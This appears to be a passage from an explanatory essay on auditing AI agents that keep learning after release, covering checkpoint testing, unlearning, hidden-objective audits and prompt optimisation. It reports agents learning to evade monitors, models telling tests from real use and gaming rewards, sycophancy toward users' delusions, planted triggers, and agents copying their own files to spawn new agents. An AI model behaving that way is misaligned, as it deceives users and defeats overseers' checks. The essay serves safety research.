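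Composer learned shortcuts to its reward, and an agent could learn to evade oversight in the same way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if an agent sees and learns from a monitor's scores, the scores will in effect train it to get past the monitor. The auditor's findings therefore have to stay out of training, as do reviewers' opinions of an agent's notes.

### When tests before release stop describing the agent

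Developers usually test a model before release and assume users will get the model they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates how this assumption can fail with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. By the sixth month, people are using a model that nobody has evaluated.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that repeating the full tests at regular intervals would probably take a lot of resources. Companies may instead test the original model and hope the results still apply. The post is cautiously optimistic that this will be enough for agents that learn in text and can't change very much.

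Learning after release can also undo a developer's decision to leave dangerous material out of the original training, because the agent could pick it up from users. A malicious user could supply it one example at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete training set submitted for review. A filter can examine what an agent keeps in text memory, but when the agent learns into its weights, the filter can examine only the data the agent saw.

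Much of the danger depends on whether the updates are bounded. The post calls them unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that its developer tested. One way to write a bound is:

D(modelₜ, model₀) ≤ B for every t

Here model₀ is the tested version, modelₜ is the version after t updates, D measures how differently the two behave, and B is the limit. In the post, boundedness and readability are both matters of degree. A notes file with a fixed maximum length is readable and fairly bounded. A small adapter is unreadable, and its size limits how much it can store. But it could still make the purchasing agent skip every approval, so an operator who wants to limit changes in behaviour has to measure them directly.

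Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual change, as it can with edits to a notes file. Suppose the tests allow each new version to ask for approval up to 1% less often than the last. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the agent could be asking only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% as often as the original, even though every update passed. Jackson and colleagues describe their tests as a check against the previous version, so an auditor of such a system should ask whether anyone also compares each version with a fixed one.

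*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates that are unbounded and unreadable as the worst case because they remove several protections at once. Overseers can't read a changed goal in a file, easily see it spreading between copies, or remove the memories if the agent's behaviour diverges too far. Tests before release might have made up for this, but the model has changed since they were run.

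The post suggests giving such agents a small amount of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, before each day's redeployment. This could counteract the influence of the day's work. The training may become less effective as the weights drift, because it relies on the model's existing understanding of words such as "honest".

The post expresses hope that companies won't publicly release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, and considers such releases somewhat unlikely. It predicts that companies will keep these agents for internal research and release tested snapshots. But it also predicts that open versions will appear, and that other developers may feel pressure to follow if those versions are much more capable.

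### Testing and comparing checkpoints

The simplest substitute for reading what an agent has learned is to run the same tests on each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. For the purchasing agent, the tests might include urgent orders, large orders and offers from unfamiliar suppliers. An auditor will probably notice a change that affects many requests, even an unexpected one. For example, people could see Cursor's edit rate fall without knowing about the clarifying questions.

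Rare behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose an update makes the agent skip approval in one order out of 10,000, when a particular combination of supplier and price comes up. The chance that 1,000 random test orders include at least one such case is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The agent may also behave differently during tests than in real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Tests copied from real requests are therefore safer than invented ones, though the model may still detect them.

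An auditor can also replay past requests through the models from before and after an update, just as they can after a correction to text memory. If, for example, the two models' decisions differ by more than ordinary variation on 40 of 2,000 requests, the auditor can read those 40 without needing a theory about what changed. The method misses changes that affect only requests that aren't in the log, so it is weak against a planted trigger.

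In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They gave both versions the same random text, unrelated to the training, and recorded the difference in activity over the first few tokens. When they added that difference back into the model's activity, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with this information identified the subject of the training significantly better than investigators that could only question the model.

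The method is promising for an auditor who has no specific suspicion, because it needs neither the training data nor a list of questions. But the researchers tested it on models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, and most of the signal disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the training data. An update from thousands of users is also a mixture, so one office's Norden lesson would probably leave a much fainter trace.

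AI models may eventually help auditors interpret weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* found that GPT-6 Astra can interpret and modify a machine-learning model from a plain text listing of its weights. Willison (2026), who reports the finding, reproduced one of the paper's examples with a much smaller model on a laptop. But an adapter like the one described above, applied to 100 tables of weights, has about 6.6 million numbers, probably too many to read in one pass. The interpreting model could also be wrong, so the auditor would have to check its explanation by replaying requests.

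### Searching for a hidden aim

The most direct evidence on audits in which the auditors don't know what to look for comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first taught the model about flaws in these programs, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not only a set of habits.

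Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams identified the aim. They had access to the model's internal activity and training data, and used both along with tests of its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and it failed to identify the aim.

The experiment shows that auditors can find an aim nobody has described to them, but its conditions were favourable. The teams knew they were in an audit exercise, so they had reason to expect to find something, and the aim affected many kinds of answers. Access mattered too, and an outside auditor who can only chat with the purchasing agent has the same access as the team that failed. Training data may also be less useful for auditing an agent that learns from use, because the data are other people's private conversations and the operator may delete them.

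A single false belief may be harder to find than a broad aim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models on generated documents that treated a false claim as true, then tested whether a model applied the claim to related questions, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like things it had learned normally. Many of the implanted beliefs passed, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more fragile and easier to distinguish from normally learned ones.

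The claim "Norden ships in two days" contradicts no basic fact. If training implanted it as thoroughly as those documents implanted their claims, neither the agent's confidence nor a probe of its internal activity would mark it as false. The auditor would first have to discover that the agent believed it, then compare it with delivery notes, as with any text entry.

### Removing knowledge from weights

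Unlearning means changing a model to remove some piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact. However, a model may stop giving the information without losing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by applying unlearning methods to a group of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and asking it about the others. They chose facts that nobody could guess from one another, so any improvement on the others had to come from information still in the weights.

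Retraining recovered 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from its original training, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information. The study also suggests that unlearning works better on facts learned in later fine-tuning. That is encouraging for removing lessons an agent learns while working, but an auditor should run the same kind of test before accepting that a lesson is gone.

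For example, an operator might try to remove an agent's beliefs about 40 suppliers' private discounts. The auditor would retrain a copy of the agent on the discounts of 20 suppliers and ask it about the other 20. If its answers about those 20 become much more accurate than guessing, the information is still in the agent's weights. This test needs a list of what the operator meant to remove, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody listed.

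Another approach is to plan for deletion during training. Artzi (2026) describes MemSinks, a method from Aditi Raghunathan's research group that sets aside part of a model's weights as "sinks". Each training example activates only a small subset of the sinks, and developers can later switch off that subset to unlearn the example. If sinks reliably captured what was specific to each example, operators would regain something close to the ability to delete a single entry. The sinks must be built in from the start, so they wouldn't help with an agent that has already learned in the ordinary way.

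The most dependable method is to return to a checkpoint from before the bad example and retrain without it. The last row of the table shows the result in the toy model. The operator has to repeat all the later learning, and must have kept the checkpoints and the training data. Dropping an adapter takes much less computation and restores the original model exactly, but the agent loses every lesson in that adapter. An operator could train a separate adapter each month, so removing one would lose only that month's lessons, as long as later adapters didn't build on it.

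### Whether text is enough

An operator has little reason to accept these losses if text memory can do the same job. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, thinks it can't do so for open-ended continual learning. He uses the term for inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on them, without outside help, as humanity has done since prehistory. He believes language models can't do this at all. If he is wrong, he would still argue that they need weight updates to do it, because models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material that was absent from their training. Centuries of new knowledge held only in the context window would be an extreme case.

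Other researchers want weight updates for ordinary work too. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that an agent's approximations need constant updating because the world is far more complex than any agent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities, "totally curable". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in weights may be closer than people commonly think, and notes that much alignment research assumes frozen weights.

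Storing what an agent learns in its weights also has practical advantages. An agent that loads 20,000 tokens of notes for each of 1,000 requests processes 20 million tokens of notes, while an adapter adds none. An adapter also needs no retrieval step, so it avoids the common failure in which a stored fact never reaches the model. The commentator Sukhareva describes a similar bet by Mira Murati's company, whose slogan is "Weights, not prompts", that a model should know a customer's field as a colleague would after a month. Sukhareva doubts that fine-tuning language models can deliver this yet.

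Learning in weights may also have a safety advantage, because retraining an agent that misbehaves in a new situation might correct the problem more robustly than adding a line to its instructions. The post that makes this argument leaves open whether a method that teaches skills well would teach values equally well.

HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that long context windows and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Attempts to train on a day's experience usually cause catastrophic forgetting, or change very little because there is so little useful data. Goedecke argues that developers already know how to make a model update its own weights, but that this is hard to automate because people need to watch training runs and step in when one goes wrong.

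Goedecke also points out that a company would probably lose what its model had learned when it moved to a newer one, as if it were replacing an engineer every six months. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Text notes carry over, although the new model may respond to them differently.

Readable notes help developers for reasons unrelated to safety. If the purchasing agent keeps choosing the wrong supplier, its developer can open the file and find the line responsible. Once developers have built their tools, tests and ways of sharing memory around text, weight-based learning will have to be considerably better to justify switching. Text could therefore become the standard if agents that learn through it keep up with those that learn in their weights, which depends on the kind of work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that bounded, readable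 updates may suffice for most jobs, while the hardest research in mathematics or cancer could still require learning in the weights.

Text has a safety disadvantage too, because an agent can copy it easily. The post cites a scenario called "Personality Self-Replication", in which agents copy the files that define their personality and use them to start new agents. An agent whose lessons were in its weights would have to steal the weights to do the same. An adapter is a smaller file, but it is useless without the matching model. The post still treats unreadable memories spreading through a shared store as the greater concern. An auditor can search a text-based agent's action log for any actions that sent notes elsewhere.

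### Combining text and weights

Prompt optimisation gives an agent some of the benefits of training in a form that people can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested it as a way to expose reward hacking. They used a method called GEPA, which works in a loop:

1. A model answers many training examples under some initial instructions.
2. A reward function scores the answers.
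3. A second model reads the examples, answers and scores, and proposes better instructions.
4. The program keeps the instructions that score best and repeats the process.

The weights never change, so whatever the process learns has to be in the instructions. Biddulph and Carroll compared this process with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users' stored memories showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the reward favoured hiding flaws in the model's own word puzzles.

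When the optimised instructions led to frequent cheating, the instructions themselves described the cheating in a significant majority of cases. Models with retrained weights that cheated at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the case of the delusions, the instructions explained how to sort users into sceptics and believers and what to tell each group. The retrained models almost never mentioned treating the groups differently.

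The researchers then had a language model delete the harmful parts of the instructions. Cheating fell, and performance on the intended task improved. The edit removed the harmful lesson and kept the useful ones, which is hard to do when lessons are stored in weights. Biddulph and Carroll also automatically removed lines that didn't contribute to the reward, so that a person would have less to read.

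If the office rewarded its purchasing agent for fast deliveries, reinforcement learning might make the agent slightly more inclined to skip approval. Prompt optimisation would probably produce a line such as "Place orders under 50 euros immediately", which the manager could delete.

The method has limits. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as retraining the weights. Instructions also don't reveal a habit the model already had, because the model shows it without being told to. In some cases, deleting the main description left fragments that still caused some cheating. One instruction, to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", made the model more likely to confirm delusions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) separately tested a different prompt optimiser, which did not reliably bring models' actions closer to their values and in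 one condition moved them further away. That test used only 25 examples to optimise the prompts and 25 to evaluate them.

Examples from a retrained model can help a prompt optimiser find better instructions, even without that model's reasoning. An auditor can therefore use prompt optimisation to put part of what a model learned into words after its weights have changed. To find what the instructions miss, a reader commenting on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* proposed comparing the internal activity of the retrained and prompted models and using interpretability tools to describe the difference. Nobody had tried this when the comment appeared.

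Developers could also divide the lessons by risk. The purchasing agent might learn suppliers' delivery times in its weights, while anything about spending, permissions or its own role stays in text that the manager approves. Training on the same orders could still build a habit about approval into the weights, so developers would need to test the division regularly. A monitor could help by checking each action before any weight update and withholding the update if it rejects the action. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that such a rule would reduce capability only slightly, provided that people keep control over when the agent learns.
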